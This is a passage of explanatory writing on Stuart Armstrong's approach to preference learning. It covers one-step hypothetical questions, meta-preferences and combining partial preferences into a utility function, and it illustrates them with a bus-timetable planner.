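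Armstrong agrees that the answers will contradict one another depending on wording and timing, and he expects this to happen more often than with everyday questions. But he says the contradictions will not be random, and that the way the answers vary is informative. When a commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to invent them, he answered that it was a bit of both. Another commenter noted that someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow, which Armstrong treats as a preference that depends on circumstances. That can explain any single reversal, but if every change of mind counts as a change of circumstances, a later answer can never show that an earlier one was a mistake.

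The last step is to combine the partial preferences into one *utility function*, which scores whole outcomes the way a reward function scores steps. *Full toy model for preference learning* does this for a simple imaginary agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete. The method also uses *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be less swayed by advertising. In the violin example, such a meta-preference might reduce the weight of answers that included the word "handmade". *Ultra-simplified research agenda* suggests that one way to define the understanding of human minds an AI system needs is through people's internal valuations of hypothetical actions and events. Armstrong thinks designers will have to build that understanding in deliberately.

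For the bus network, one-step hypotheticals could help only indirectly. Reddy and colleagues doubted judgements like the planner's first reaction to a 200-page timetable. But she can say whether she would rather have forty people wait three minutes longer or one wheelchair user wait an hour. A computer could collect many such judgements, predict who would wait under each timetable, and find the timetable that best fits her judgements. She would not have to judge the timetable, but she would have to trust the predictions and the way the computer combined her answers.

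That combination can reach several different results, just as long reflection can. The planner may favour the forty people when she sees the numbers and the wheelchair user when she reads his name. Armstrong would let her meta-preferences decide which answer should count for more. If she has no meta-preference about this, the timetable will depend on a default weight that somebody else chose.
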